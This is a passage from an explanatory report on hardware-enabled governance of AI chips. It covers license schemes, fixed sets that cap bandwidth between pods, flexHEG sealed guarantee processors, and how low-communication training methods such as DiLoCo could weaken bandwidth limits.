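That figure is a share of the transistors and doesn't include the effort of fitting the blocks into the layout. Petrie concedes that the blocks could complicate the physical design and that a faulty one could stop legitimate work.

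Petrie's design tries to reverse the usual security problem, in which the defender has to succeed every time and the attacker only once. An attacker with physical access has to defeat most of the blocks on a chip without damaging the surrounding circuits, and then do the same on the next chip. The main design also leaves no secret to steal from the chip, because the blocks contain only the issuer's public key, wired into the circuit.

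This meets Rohlf's test for such mechanisms, that the cost of an attack should rise at least in proportion to the number of chips, but only for physical attacks. If every block had the same design flaw, one attack would unlock all 10,000 blocks on every chip. Petrie therefore proposes mixing several designs on each chip. Some blocks would use a counter in place of random numbers, others a different type of encryption, and some no cryptography at all. The blocks without cryptography would store 10,000 secret bits that the issuer also knows, and each license would have to supply the 50 bits that the block requested. The mixture makes a single fatal flaw less likely, though engineers would have to design and check each variant. Ansari also considers the layout a weakness because the blocks lie exposed across the surface of the chip, with no sealed boundary around them.

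The blocks also send more data than a single device number. A nonce takes up 16 bytes, so a chip with 10,000 blocks would output 160 kilobytes in each round. (Petrie's estimate of about 10 kilobytes fits a chip with closer to 1,000 blocks.) A network can easily carry either amount, but Petrie expects objections from operators of data centers that keep their machines offline for security. They would have to let out a regular stream of random-looking numbers, in which someone could hide stolen data.

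### Intel On Demand

Licensing by the chip's maker has a commercial precedent. O'Gara and colleagues point to Intel On Demand, which required customers to buy licenses for certain functions of their server processors. Buyers could unlock a function permanently with one payment or pay according to use. Intel's documentation describes hardware that could attest to both its license state and its meter readings.

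Intel appears to have dropped its pay-as-you-go chip licensing. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* reports that the company archived the supporting software in November 2025 and took most of the documents off its website. The feature came with fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors, but HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* found no sign of it on the Xeon 6.

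Intel On Demand is evidence that the parts of a licensing system can work together in a commercial chip. It is much weaker evidence that AI licensing would be secure. Intel licensed extras, such as circuits that speed up data analysis, and a customer who didn't pay still had a working processor. Customers therefore had less incentive to break the lock than an AI developer would have if a refused license ended a training run worth many millions of dollars.

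Its reception was less encouraging, as customers complained that they were paying twice for circuits already inside a chip they owned. Free licenses could avoid that complaint for AI chips, but owners would still have bought hardware that somebody else can switch off. Petrie thinks manufacturers might accept this if it let them sell to customers whom export controls now rule out.

### Who holds the keys

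Anyone who stole the issuer's private key could write valid licenses for every chip that accepts that key. Petrie suggests keeping keys in dedicated security hardware and using different keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft exposes only one batch. The main protection is to require several signatures on each license.

The number of signatures a license requires is a political choice as much as a security setting. Suppose a chip accepts a license only if six of nine regulators have signed it. A thief would need six keys to forge a license, and the system would still work if three regulators lost theirs. But any four regulators could shut down every chip by refusing to sign, and any six could keep a run going over the objections of the other three. If all nine had to sign, theft would be harder, but each regulator would have a veto and a single lost key would eventually stop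 every chip.

Licensing can shut down chips by mistake. The chips in a training run wait for each other, so one chip without a license can stall the other 3,199 in the reference run. If one license in a thousand arrived late or failed to load, that run would stall about ten times with monthly licenses and nearly 300 times with daily ones. Power cuts can also cause delays, because both of Petrie's designs restart with an allowance of zero. The firmware version can load a spare license from memory, but the security blocks generate new nonces and need new licenses. If a data center using them lost its power and its connection at the same time, it would stand idle until someone restored contact.

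Petrie would make licenses last for days, so that operators have time to repair a broken link, and would arrange emergency delivery by satellite or on physical media. The issuer would keep backup keys in several countries or regions, since losing every key would disable the chips permanently. These are reasonable precautions against accidents, but longer licenses also let chips run for longer after the issuer deliberately refuses to renew them. Weekly licenses look like a fair compromise for the reference run, because operators could survive an outage of several days, and after a refusal the chips could do at most another 8% of the run's computation.

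The objection to the issuer's power is harder to address with engineering. O'Gara and colleagues warn that regulators who can see and restrict what chips do might hold back legitimate business or intrude on personal freedoms. An issuer could also withhold licenses in a trade dispute unrelated to AI safety. The CAIS Action Fund, which supports a scheme for checking where chips are, stresses that its scheme is not a "kill switch" because it could not disable a chip. Supporters of licensing can't offer that assurance, because licensing is designed to disable chips without a valid license.

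The power to license chips can be divided. Petrie would have chip manufacturers only deliver finished licenses and take no part in licensing decisions, because they have commercial interests at stake. Requiring several regulators to sign each license would stop any one of them from licensing a favored company alone. It would also stop any one of them from cutting off a rival alone, provided not all of them had to sign.

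In the firmware version, however, whoever controls the manufacturer's signing key can bypass the regulators, no matter how many of them are supposed to agree. The regulators' public keys are part of the firmware, and the chip accepts any firmware signed with the manufacturer's key, so an update can replace the regulators' keys or remove the license check. Petrie's security blocks prevent this by fixing the public keys in the circuit during manufacture. But nobody can replace those keys later, so if thieves collect enough of the matching private keys, the affected chips will accept forged licenses for as long as they work.

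## Fixed-set mechanisms: limiting how many chips can work together

A fixed set lets every chip run at full speed but keeps the links between pods slow, which makes it hard to train one model on large numbers of chips. Unlike licensing, it needs no regular renewals, so an owner who follows the rule doesn't depend on an issuer's continued approval.

### Why slow links affect training more than serving

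Large training runs usually give each group of chips a full copy of the model and its own share of the data. After every batch, the groups exchange and average their gradients, one for each weight. But if a finished model fits inside one pod, the heavy traffic stays in that pod when the model serves users, and only text goes in and out.

Scher and Thiergart estimated this gap for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights. Meta did most of the training with 128 H100s per copy of the model. They estimate that each group of 128 chips needs 6.2 seconds to process a batch and then must share about 810 GB of gradients, at two bytes each. To share gradients as fast as it produces them, the group would have to send and receive 131 GB/s. The same 128 chips could process about 40,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of users' prompts per second. At 17 bits per token, that is 85 KB/s, about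 1.5 million times less than training requires.

A limit between those two figures would slow ordinary training without affecting a text service. However, developers have been finding ways to train with much less communication.

### Limits outside the chip and inside it

The simplest version uses existing chips and slow cables. Scher and Thiergart's example is a pod of 128 chips that communicate with each other at more than 400 Gb/s but with the outside at only 1 Mb/s. They would have inspectors and cameras watch the wiring, and would monitor the supply of approved cables in case somebody had altered them to carry more data. A pod might also need a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, because a hidden transmitter as fast as a 5G phone could connect it to a training run.

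These limits are easy to reverse. If large training runs became safe, operators could put the fast cables back. A government that decided to leave the agreement could do the same.

RAND's fixed set builds the limit into the chips. As O'Gara and colleagues describe it, the chips check for altered firmware and for extra chips on the network, and stop working if they find either. O'Gara and colleagues also describe a looser version, the adjustable cap, in which chips identify each other cryptographically and a regulator can raise or lower how many others each chip may communicate with.

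It is unclear which component should enforce either rule. Cluster management software can map how all the chips connect, but the owner runs that software. Network cards and switches can detect only the devices directly attached to them. One solution is to encrypt all traffic leaving a chip and control who gets the keys, which a flexHEG's guarantee processor could do.

A fixed set also needs a way to admit replacements, because chips in large clusters fail often enough that operators have to swap them regularly. An attacker could try to use the same procedure to add unauthorized chips.

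An attacker also doesn't have to break every chip. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a few compromised devices could pass averaged gradients from one pod to another. The reference run would fill 13 pods of 256 chips, so one compromised device in each might in principle be enough, whereas an attacker would have to defeat a per-chip license on all 3,200 chips. Data could also leave through a chip's ordinary connection to the server's main processor, although training that way would probably be slower.

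In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, requested proposals for technical limits built into restricted AI chips that would keep them from training large models. BIS said it could then exempt such chips from the controls. Its example was a set of up to 256 AI chips that could communicate outside the set at no more than 1 GB/s in at least one direction. The devices would identify each other by cryptographic signature, with the private keys held in a tamperproof root of trust. BIS also asked how long such products would take to reach the market, what they would cost and whether anyone would buy them. The rule that included this request also removed interconnect bandwidth from the tests that decide which chips need a license, according to BIS's summary (2023).

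Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, proposes a similar trade in rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*. The proposal, written for the export rules of early 2025, would cut the number of H100-equivalents that a company in certain less trusted countries could import each year without a license from 1,700 to 200. The limit would stay at 1,700 for chips with certified security features, which could include fixed sets. Burga would not rely on such features for exports to China or Russia, because a determined state might get around them.

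### What a 1 GB/s limit allows

Suppose the reference run trains a model with 100 billion weights. Its gradients take up 200 GB, so one exchange at 1 GB/s takes 200 seconds. Training takes roughly 6 FLOP per weight for each token. With batches of 16 million tokens, as in Llama's training, the 3,200 chips would finish a batch in about

(6 × 10^11 × 1.6 × 10^7) ÷ (3,200 × 4 × 10^14) = 7.5 seconds.

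If the chips then waited 200 seconds for the gradients, the 90-day run would take almost seven years. A single pod of 256 chips could finish in about three years, so linking the pods would make training slower. The BIS example works well against ordinary training.

But the developer can send less data and send it less often. Rounding each gradient to four bits cuts the exchange to 50 GB, which takes 50 seconds. If the pods exchange data only once every 1,000 seconds, or about every 133 batches, the waiting adds 5% to the run, which then takes about 95 days.

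The time for one exchange depends heavily on the limit and on how far the developer can compress the data:

| Data in one exchange | At 1 GB/s | At 1 Mb/s |
|---|---|---|
| 200 GB (two bytes per gradient) | 200 seconds | 18.5 days |
| 50 GB (four bits per gradient) | 50 seconds | 4.6 days |
| 1.7 GB (117-fold compression) | 1.7 seconds | 3.8 hours |

A text service needs far less bandwidth than the 1 GB/s that BIS's example allows a single pod. A service that produced a million tokens a second would send out about 2.1 MB/s, or 0.2% of that limit. On Scher and Thiergart's figures, generating that much text would take about 125 pods of 128 chips, so each pod would need only 17 KB/s.

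### Training with fewer exchanges

Whether the 95-day run is realistic depends on how well a model learns when its pods rarely communicate. The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, which Arthur Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team sets out the procedure in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026):

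1. Every pod starts with the same weights and trains on its own data for H batches without contacting the others.
2. Each pod subtracts its current weights from those it had at the last exchange.
3. The pods average these differences:

   Δ = (1/M) × Σ (old weights − new weights), summed over the M pods.

4. They treat Δ as if it were a gradient and use it to update the shared weights, with momentum, meaning that part of each earlier update carries over into the next. Douillard and colleagues found that this gives much better models than simply averaging the weights.

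Total traffic falls by a factor of H. In the 2023 experiments, a model with 150 million weights did about as well as with ordinary training, although the pods communicated only once every 500 batches. OpenDiLoCo, a 2024 replication that Scher and Thiergart also review, reached 1.1 billion weights. That model did slightly worse than with ordinary training when the pods communicated every 125 batches, and worse still at every 500. The example above uses 133 batches, which is close to the more successful setting, but its model is about 90 times as large.

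DiLoCo still sends all its data in one burst, so the pods need a fast link for a short time. Streaming DiLoCo (Douillard and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by splitting the weights into fragments and exchanging them at different times. The pods also keep computing while the data travels, with little loss of quality if the delay is short. In the example, sending 50 GB over 1,000 seconds requires only 50 MB/s, so the 5% wait could largely disappear.

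Compression can go well beyond four bits. A 2023 method called CocktailSGD shrank gradients 117-fold without hurting results, but only in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts an existing model. Scher and Thiergart think combining compression with infrequent exchanges would probably work and cut traffic around 10,000-fold. They got this figure by multiplying the two separate reductions, which they admit is imprecise.

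Newer versions need less coordination. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) does not require all workers to synchronize fully at each exchange, and only keeps their disagreement low. In its experiments, models learned about as well as with DiLoCo, while chips spent more of their time computing and failed connections disrupted training less.

Google has a commercial reason to develop these methods, apart from any wish to evade limits, because one broken chip can stall an ordinary training run. Decoupled DiLoCo divides the chips into "learners" that never wait for each other, and a central program merges whatever updates arrive in time. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips, 16 learners kept the cluster doing useful work 86% of the time, compared with 40% for a single tightly linked group. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team reports that model quality was comparable to ordinary training on text and image tasks.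 The failures were simulated, and the real experiments used on the order of a thousand chips. But the reference run would need only 13 pods of BIS's size, fewer than the 16 learners in the simulation.

### Has low-communication training reached the frontier?

The largest public tests have trained models over the internet. INTELLECT-1 trained a model with 10 billion weights on a trillion tokens, and Psyche Consilience is a training run for a model with 40 billion weights. Both admitted only approved participants. *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports a training run that anybody could join, for a model with 72 billion weights, and describes it as substantially larger than earlier runs on globally distributed hardware. The finished model was broadly competitive with similarly sized models trained in ordinary data centers.

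These runs are still small by frontier standards, so they don't show that low-communication training can produce a frontier model. INTELLECT-1 took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, while Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25, more than 600 times as much. A model the size of Covenant-72B would have to train on 23 trillion tokens to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, compared with the 15.6 trillion used for Llama. Training it on a trillion tokens, as in INTELLECT-1, would take about 4% of the threshold.

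They nevertheless cast doubt on a limit of 1 GB/s. Covenant's participants used commodity internet links, which are usually slower than that, so the limit BIS gave as an example would probably not have stopped them. A company or government with thousands of chips in fixed sets would not share internet projects' shortage of chips, and it would also have fast links within each pod, which most volunteers lack.

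The main uncertainty is how well low-communication training would work for larger models. The OpenDiLoCo results suggest that models learn less well as exchanges become rarer, and nobody has published a test of the method on a model with hundreds of billions of weights. A developer could make up for a modest loss in quality by training for longer. If the method needed 20% more computation to reach the same quality, the 95-day run would take about 114 days, which would be inconvenient but would not prevent the run.

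### Tighter limits

The obvious response is to slow the links further. The run in the example needs only 50 MB/s, so a limit slows it only if set below that speed. To make the run take 100 times as long, the limit would have to be about 0.5 MB/s, or 4 Mb/s.

Scher and Thiergart arrived at their 1 Mb/s limit in a similar way. They assumed that a developer training Llama could send 100 times less data, 100 times less often, which would reduce the required bandwidth from 131 GB/s to 13 MB/s. They then set the limit about 100 times lower than that.

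That margin depends on the model. One with 100 billion weights has a quarter as much data to exchange as Llama. If the developer also compressed the data 117-fold and ran 500 batches between exchanges, the pods would have 1.7 GB to send every 3,750 seconds. Sending that at 1 Mb/s takes 3.8 hours, so the run would take less than four times as long, not 100 times, and would finish in about 11 months. Nobody has demonstrated that combination at this size, and the evidence from smaller models suggests that quality would suffer. Still, 1 Mb/s looks less like a permanent barrier than the hundredfold margin implies.

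A developer could also divide the model, giving each pod a few layers and passing intermediate results from pod to pod. This method, called pipeline parallelism, needs less bandwidth than exchanging all the gradients after every batch. Scher and Thiergart calculate that with 1 Mb/s between pods, a large model designed for this purpose could process only 12.5 tokens per second, or 1,250 with hundredfold compression, compared with 2.6 million in Llama's training. The limit is much more effective against this method, unless developers find model designs that pass far less data between layers.

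Scher and Thiergart doubt that better training methods will ever completely close the gap between gradients and text, but they expect the right limit to change over time. That favors slow cables or an adjustable cap over a limit fixed at the factory. A permanent limit of 1 GB/s on a chip sold in 2023 would already be out of date. However, an attacker could try to raise a cap that regulators can adjust.

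### Smaller pods

With DiLoCo, each pod must hold in memory a full copy of the model, its gradients and the running averages that guide each update. In common setups this takes about 16 bytes per weight, while serving the model takes two bytes or fewer per weight, plus some working memory. A pod of 16 H100s has 1,280 GB of memory, which is enough to serve Llama 3.1 405B (810 GB) but not to train even the 100-billion-weight model (about 1,600 GB).

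Pods of 16 would therefore push developers toward splitting a model between pods, which is where slow links reduce performance most. Developers could partly avoid this by storing the model's numbers less precisely or moving some of them into the server's ordinary memory. Newer chips also have more memory, so a limit on the number of chips would gradually weaken, and total memory per pod would be a better measure.

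Small pods also make it harder to serve large models. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each wouldn't fit in the memory of 16 H100s, and Llama already doesn't fit in eight. Scher and Thiergart chose 128 chips partly because models run more efficiently when more chips share the work. Regulators would have to decide how large a model ordinary customers should be able to use, and that size would increase as models grew.

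### What the limits cost legitimate users

Most users would hardly notice a 1 GB/s limit. Loading Llama's weights into a pod would take 13.5 minutes. A university or small company could still train on one pod of 256 chips, which can perform about 8 × 10^23 FLOP in 90 days.

At 1 Mb/s, loading the same model would take 75 days. Scher and Thiergart suggest a physical switch that occasionally restores the fast connection, for instance once every 48 hours. Pods could misuse that window to exchange gradients, but they would train for about 23,000 batches between exchanges, far more than in the published experiments.

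Pictures and video are harder to accommodate. A 1 MB image would take eight seconds to leave the pod, and no other chip there could send anything during that time. Scher and Thiergart accept that a strict limit might rule out image generation on most pods. Some pods could have faster links in exchange for closer oversight.

Limiting only the data that leaves a pod would avoid several of these problems. A pod has to send out its gradients to take part in a training run, so a strict output limit is enough to slow the run. Input could stay fast, which would let operators load models quickly and let users submit pictures and long documents, though the output limit would still slow image generation. BIS's wording allows this approach because it requires a limit in only one direction.

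Reinforcement learning is the most awkward case because it mixes training with inference. The model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, and sending them to another pod as text takes little bandwidth. IFP's *The H20 Problem* notes that developers now use chips designed for inference for this and for writing synthetic training data.

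A developer could therefore use hundreds of pods to generate attempts and a single pod to update the weights. In the reference case, one pod of 256 chips could handle the updates if they made up no more than 8% of the total computation. The rest would be inference, which a fixed set is designed to allow. The training pod would have to get the updated weights back to the other pods, but at 1 GB/s it could send 200 GB to an ordinary server in 200 seconds, and the server could pass copies on.

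A strict output limit would make this much harder. At 1 Mb/s, each new set of weights would take 18.5 days to leave the training pod unless the developer compressed it. Legitimate reinforcement learning would slow down just as much, except for models small enough to train and run within one pod. The limit would not affect synthetic data generation, since text flows in one direction and no weights have to return.

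### Adding meters

Because Streaming DiLoCo can spread its traffic evenly, the total data a pod sends matters more than how fast it can send it. A meter on the outgoing link could enforce a daily allowance. The pods in the example would each send about 4.3 TB a day, while a pod of 128 chips writing text at the rate above would send about 1.5 GB. An allowance of 10 GB a day would slow training about as much as a constant limit of 1 Mb/s, but would still let a pod send an occasional image at full speed.

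Meters on the chips would add a different kind of evidence. O'Gara and colleagues list steady, high utilization and regular communication patterns among the signs of large-scale training. If fixed sets also needed licenses, the license issuer could ask for an explanation when dozens of pods ran at a constant load and sent out similar amounts of data. A developer could disguise the pattern by adding pointless work or varying the load, but this would slow the training somewhat.

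Counting the computation in each pod would make fixed sets less vulnerable to further improvements in low-communication training, because the count doesn't depend on how often the pods communicate. But each of the 13 pods in the reference run would stay below 10^24 FLOP, so a regulator would have to establish that all of them had worked on the same model to see the full 10^25.

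## FlexHEGs: a sealed processor that checks what an AI chip does

To find out whether 13 pods have been training the same model, a regulator needs chip records that the owner can't fake. FlexHEGs would produce such records and could also block work that breaks a rule. ARIA, a British research funding agency, commissioned a detailed three-part study of the design, dated April 2025. Petrie and colleagues wrote the overview. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) compares ways to build the device, and *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines how rival states could use it.

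### The parts

A flexHEG puts the AI chip, its memory and a guarantee processor inside one secure enclosure. The guarantee processor is a small general-purpose computer that stores the rules, checks the AI chip's work and signs the results. It can be far less powerful than the AI chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest that it should be able to repeat the work of one of the 192 processing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, about 0.5% of the total. That is enough for spot checks. If it rechecked one in 192 results at random, and 1,000 results were false, it would have about a 0.5% chance of missing them all.

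All data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip have to pass through the interlock, so the guarantee processor can read the traffic, block it, or encrypt it on the way out. The design doesn't depend on trusting the AI chip's internal circuits, which helps because manufacturers keep those circuits secret.

Engineers could place the interlock close to the AI chip's memory, where the most data passes, or further out, where it would have less traffic to handle. Petrie and Aarne estimate how much of an H100's computing power it would take to encrypt the traffic at three points:

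| Traffic | Speed | Share of computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Between the chip and its memory | 3,000 GB/s | 11% |
| Over NVLink, Nvidia's fast link between GPUs | 900 GB/s | 3% |
| To the rest of the data center | 128 GB/s | 0.5% |

The enclosure's sensors and self-disabling circuit are separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can set them off remotely. When the sensors detect a break-in, the circuit erases the secret keys. In the strictest version, it also destroys the AI chip, for example by discharging capacitors into it. False alarms would be expensive. If each circuit misfired once every ten years on average, the reference run would lose about 79 of its 3,200 chips in 90 days.

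An enclosure could hold one chip, a tray of several, or a whole rack. Large enclosures are quicker to design because they don't have to fit tightly around a particular chip. But one break-in exposes more chips, and with more parts inside, repairs are needed more often. Meta recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100s. At that rate, the reference run would have about 155. Technicians couldn't simply open a sealed rack to replace a part, so it would need spare chips inside. The enclosure also has to let heat out, and a Blackwell chip can give off 1,200 watts. One option is to circulate liquid inside the enclosure and pass the heat through the wall with a heat exchanger.

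### One workload, from declaration to signed record

Suppose a developer wants to do the reference run on flexHEG chips, and the rules allow training runs below 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The designs leave many details open, but the run would go roughly like this:

1. The developer lists the chips and states which of them need to communicate. The guarantee processors set up encrypted links between those chips.
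2. The developer's software declares the work as a compute graph, which is a map of the mathematical operations, the data each one uses and the data it produces.
3. The guarantee processors check the graph against the rules.
4. If the work complies, the interlocks let it proceed. If it doesn't, they block it.
5. During the run, the guarantee processors recompute random samples of the results and confirm that incoming data really came from the declared chips.
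6. Each guarantee processor signs a receipt for the data it handled, and the processors combine these into broader receipts. The last one might state only that the finished weights took less than 2 × 10^25 FLOP.
7. The developer shows this receipt to the regulator, who can check the signature but learns nothing else about the model.

If the developer declares the whole graph in advance, permission comes before the run starts. That doesn't work for models that use different parts of the network for different words, because their operations depend on the data. Their software has to declare each operation as it happens, and the guarantee processors check the growing log at intervals, so they may detect a violation only after some of the forbidden work is done.

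Logs for the reference run would grow by 32 MB per second, reaching about 250 TB over 90 days, if each chip performs ten operations a second and each operation takes 1 KB to describe, as Petrie and Aarne assume. The true figure is probably several times higher, because a chip at the reference speed can multiply two 16,000-by-16,000 matrices about 50 times a second. Guarantee processors would have to summarize their own parts of the log and combine the summaries. This is fairly easy for a total such as FLOP but harder for a rule against a particular training method, since each chip on its own may appear to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication.

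Petrie and Aarne consider three alternatives to compute graphs. The simplest is to save occasional snapshots of memory for inspectors, as Shavit proposed, but this reveals trade secrets and takes skilled engineers a lot of time. Another is for software to guess the type of work from power use and traffic patterns. This takes no effort from the developer, but an owner willing to fail the test could keep adjusting a forbidden run until it passed. The third is to limit developers to a fixed set of approved functions, which is easier to check but would force them to change how they work. Petrie and Aarne favor declaring each operation as it happens, but say this needs significant research.

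A skilled attacker might be able to fool spot checks by feeding false data to a guarantee processor outside the AI chip, because that processor has to read the chip's memory through several other components. Petrie and Aarne leave open how hard it would be to fake a whole training run this way.

### Encrypted cluster formation

The encrypted links in the first step do more than keep data secret. They also determine which chips can work together.

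Each guarantee processor has a private key and a matching public key. It reads the developer's list to find the chips it will send data to, then gets their public keys. It can look these up in a local table or request them from an outside governance service, which may refuse or set limits on bandwidth or time. The guarantee processor generates a random session key to encrypt its outgoing data and sends each approved recipient a copy of that key, encrypted with the recipient's public key. Recipients decrypt the session key with their private keys and use it to read the data, which is unreadable to any chip not on the list.

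A governance service could enforce a fixed set by releasing public keys only within a pod of 256 chips, which would keep those chips from sharing readable data with any others. The service would also learn the layout of every cluster before work began, whereas local tables would keep that layout private.

Each chip uses one session key for all its recipients, so it can encrypt gradients once and send them to a hundred other chips. But an attacker who breaks open one chip gets the session keys of every chip that was sending data to it, and could then read that data or forge more of it. Chips could make forgery harder by occasionally using their private keys to sign a summary of what they had sent. Network switches that add up gradients in transit would also need guarantee processors, because they have to decrypt the data first.

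### Ways to build one

A flexHEG could be anything from a software package to a new AI chip. Petrie and Aarne compare several options:

| Option | What it can observe | Work required | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software on the server's main processor | Programs and data loaded through that software | New software that uses existing confidential computing | The owner can run other software instead |
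| Firmware on the AI chip's own control processors | The chip's internal state | An update signed by the manufacturer | Outsiders can't easily audit a proprietary chip |
| Plug-in management module | Power use and possibly memory | A replacement for an existing server part | It is off the main data path, so its readings are easier to fake |
| Network controller | Traffic leaving the server and possibly memory | Modified firmware or a new network card | It misses direct links between chips |
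| Processor inside the memory | Weights and other working data | New memory chips | Current memory has little or no processing ability |
| Part of the AI chip, or a small chip beside it | Potentially all traffic and internal state | A new design from the manufacturer | Slowest to reach data centers |

Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that data center owners would accept 1 to 2% in extra costs in normal circumstances, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% if top decision-makers fully supported the plan.

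They think the best choice for an outside team is the network controller, the card that connects a server to the rest of the data center. Modern versions can run programs and encrypt up to 800 gigabits per second, and Amazon already uses its own as a security barrier. But cloud companies have built their own networking systems around these cards and might find them costly to replace.

Network controllers also don't handle all the data that GPUs exchange. In Nvidia's NVL72 rack, 72 Blackwell GPUs exchange data over NVLink, which bypasses the controllers. A flexHEG that relied on the controllers would mostly monitor data entering and leaving the rack, so the natural choice would be to enclose the whole rack. At 72 chips per rack, 3,200 chips would fill 45 racks.

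Building the guarantee processor into the AI chip would give it the best access and make it hardest to remove. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add it to all leading designs. Older chips would then take 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop being useful for the most advanced training. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when manufacturers start work.

### How the rules change

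A guarantee processor accepts new rules only if enough authorized parties have signed them, as with a license that needs six of nine regulators to sign. Small adjustments could need fewer signatures than a complete replacement. An update can change the list of signers, so whoever controls updates can transfer that control to someone else.

For an international agreement, Aarne and Petrie suggest requiring every major state or bloc to sign each new set of rules. Each set would expire after a fixed time, perhaps three months, and the chips would then lock until their owners installed another. If the signers couldn't agree on new rules, a majority could extend the old ones, so no single state could shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign.

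With a three-month expiry period, an owner could keep using the old rules long enough to complete the entire reference run. A shorter period would prevent this but require more frequent updates.

Unanimous approval makes it hard to misuse the rules for one country's benefit, but it also lets the signer least worried about AI risks block any new restriction. A two-thirds vote would avoid that, though a group of states could then write rules that slow the type of chip a rival uses.

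Extensions could also be misused. If a single signature could extend the old rules, a state could publicly approve a stricter set, secretly sign an extension of the old one, and use it in a hidden data center. Requiring more signatures makes this harder. With only three signers, however, two could form a majority and threaten to let every chip lock unless the third met their demands. Alternatively, each state's signing key could be kept in a separate flexHEG device that would number everything it signed and would not sign conflicting versions. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

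### What protects the chip's owner

The owner of an AI chip has reason to worry that a sealed processor made by someone else will spy on the work or shut it down. In *flexHEG*, a talk on the original concept, Dalrymple (2025) treated the owner's trust as a requirement and ruled out hidden surveillance channels.

The main safeguard against secret functions is an open design that anyone can examine. Aarne and Petrie note that people have long suspected the US National Security Agency of weakening two American encryption standards, and a weakness could be even harder to spot in a physical enclosure. They propose that experts from rival countries justify each design choice to one another. For the processor, engineers could start from OpenTitan and Caliptra, two open-source root-of-trust designs.

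A factory might not follow the published design, so Aarne and Petrie propose that independent inspectors take apart a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one of them. If an attacker needed only 13, one for each pod in the reference run, the chance would be about 1.3%. Assigning devices to buyers at random would help, because the attacker couldn't count on receiving the altered ones.

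Two blocs that distrust each other could also each supply a guarantee processor and have the device lock whenever the two processors disagreed. Neither bloc could then use a hidden back door alone, but either could sabotage the other's chips by making its own processor disagree on purpose. Aarne and Petrie suggest that an increase in overhead from 5% to 10%, for example, might be an acceptable trade-off.

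The device's configuration determines what the owner reveals. If it only verifies claims, the owner decides which receipts to show and can refuse a request, though a government might punish the refusal. One-way data links could bring in licenses and updates without letting any data out. Owners could also bind their chips to a rule for a fixed period, which would let a company or country make a credible promise without giving anyone permanent control.

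The owner of a device that enforces rules needs protection from whoever writes later rules. One proposal is a permanent fallback that always allows small clusters and certain approved programs, even after the main rules expire. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights. Nobody could force owners to update the fallback, so any security flaw in it might last as long as the chip.

Dalrymple had hoped the hardware could also reject future rules that would make chips report to an authority. That would require defining such rules precisely in a formal language and storing the definition in firmware that nobody could ever correct. Petrie and colleagues think this is most likely infeasible for early versions. Protection against new reporting rules would therefore depend on the signers choosing not to sign them, or on leaving out forced updates.

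### Four projects and the money so far

Petrie and Aarne divide the remaining work into four projects:

| Project | Expected result | Estimated effort |
|---|---|---|
| Secure enclosure | A tamper-evident design for existing data centers | 2–10 person-years |
| Guarantee processor | A review of existing network controllers and an open-source processor design | 12–44 person-years |
| Compute graph | A language for describing workloads, with ways to check the descriptions | About 24 person-years |
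| Automated checking | Programs that decide whether a workload follows the rules | 4 person-years for basic rules; at least 10 more for complex ones |

The projects total 42 person-years at the low end and 92 or more at the high end. A team of 30 could finish in roughly one and a half to three years if the projects ran smoothly in parallel. Petrie and Aarne put the cost of the whole effort at $10 million to $100 million. Even then, the enclosure would only show that someone had broken in. They treat a version that could hold off a determined state as a separate project.

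FlexHEG's proponents wanted the technology ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centers planned for the second half of the decade. But they expected deployment to take two to four years even if integration proved simple. A full-scale effort begun in April 2025 would therefore reach deployment between 2027 and 2029.

IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* proposes a three-year program costing about $30 million. The program would aim to build a prototype that works in a realistic setting (technology readiness level 5 to 6), and industry would then take over. The proposal comes from one of the flexHEG study's authors, so it is not an independent check on the cost.

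The announced funding is smaller. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) describes a grant round solely for this research, with money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute and Blake Borgeson. The fund's *Application Announcement* (2024) put the expected total at $1 million to $4 million. Longterm Wiki, a website that compiles grant records, lists $500,000 from Tallinn in 2024 for the company Saturn Data to work on prototypes. Longview Philanthropy's *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* describes a plan to give out another $2 million to $10 million, but for hardware mechanisms of all kinds. Even if both rounds had paid out in full and all the money had gone to flexHEGs, the total of $14 million would be near the bottom of Petrie and Aarne's range.

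Some flexHEG components have reached the prototype stage. By April 2025, a flexHEG prototype could take detailed measurements of a chip's power use. Such measurements are hard to fake without altering the hardware, but the device observed the chip from outside and did not control its data. Another prototype used changes in radio signals to detect intrusion into an enclosure, though its makers had tested it only with metal probes. EQTY Lab and Mithril Security were using existing confidential computing to produce signed records of how developers trained a model. OpenMined, a privacy-technology group, had used confidential computing to test a model without revealing the weights to the evaluator or the test questions to the developer.

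Several essential parts were proposed but not yet built in the 2025 study: the interlock in the network controller, the language for describing workloads, the programs that would check those descriptions, and the shared system for signing updates. The complete device was still only a design when Ansari reviewed the field in April 2026.

### One flexible platform or several fixed mechanisms

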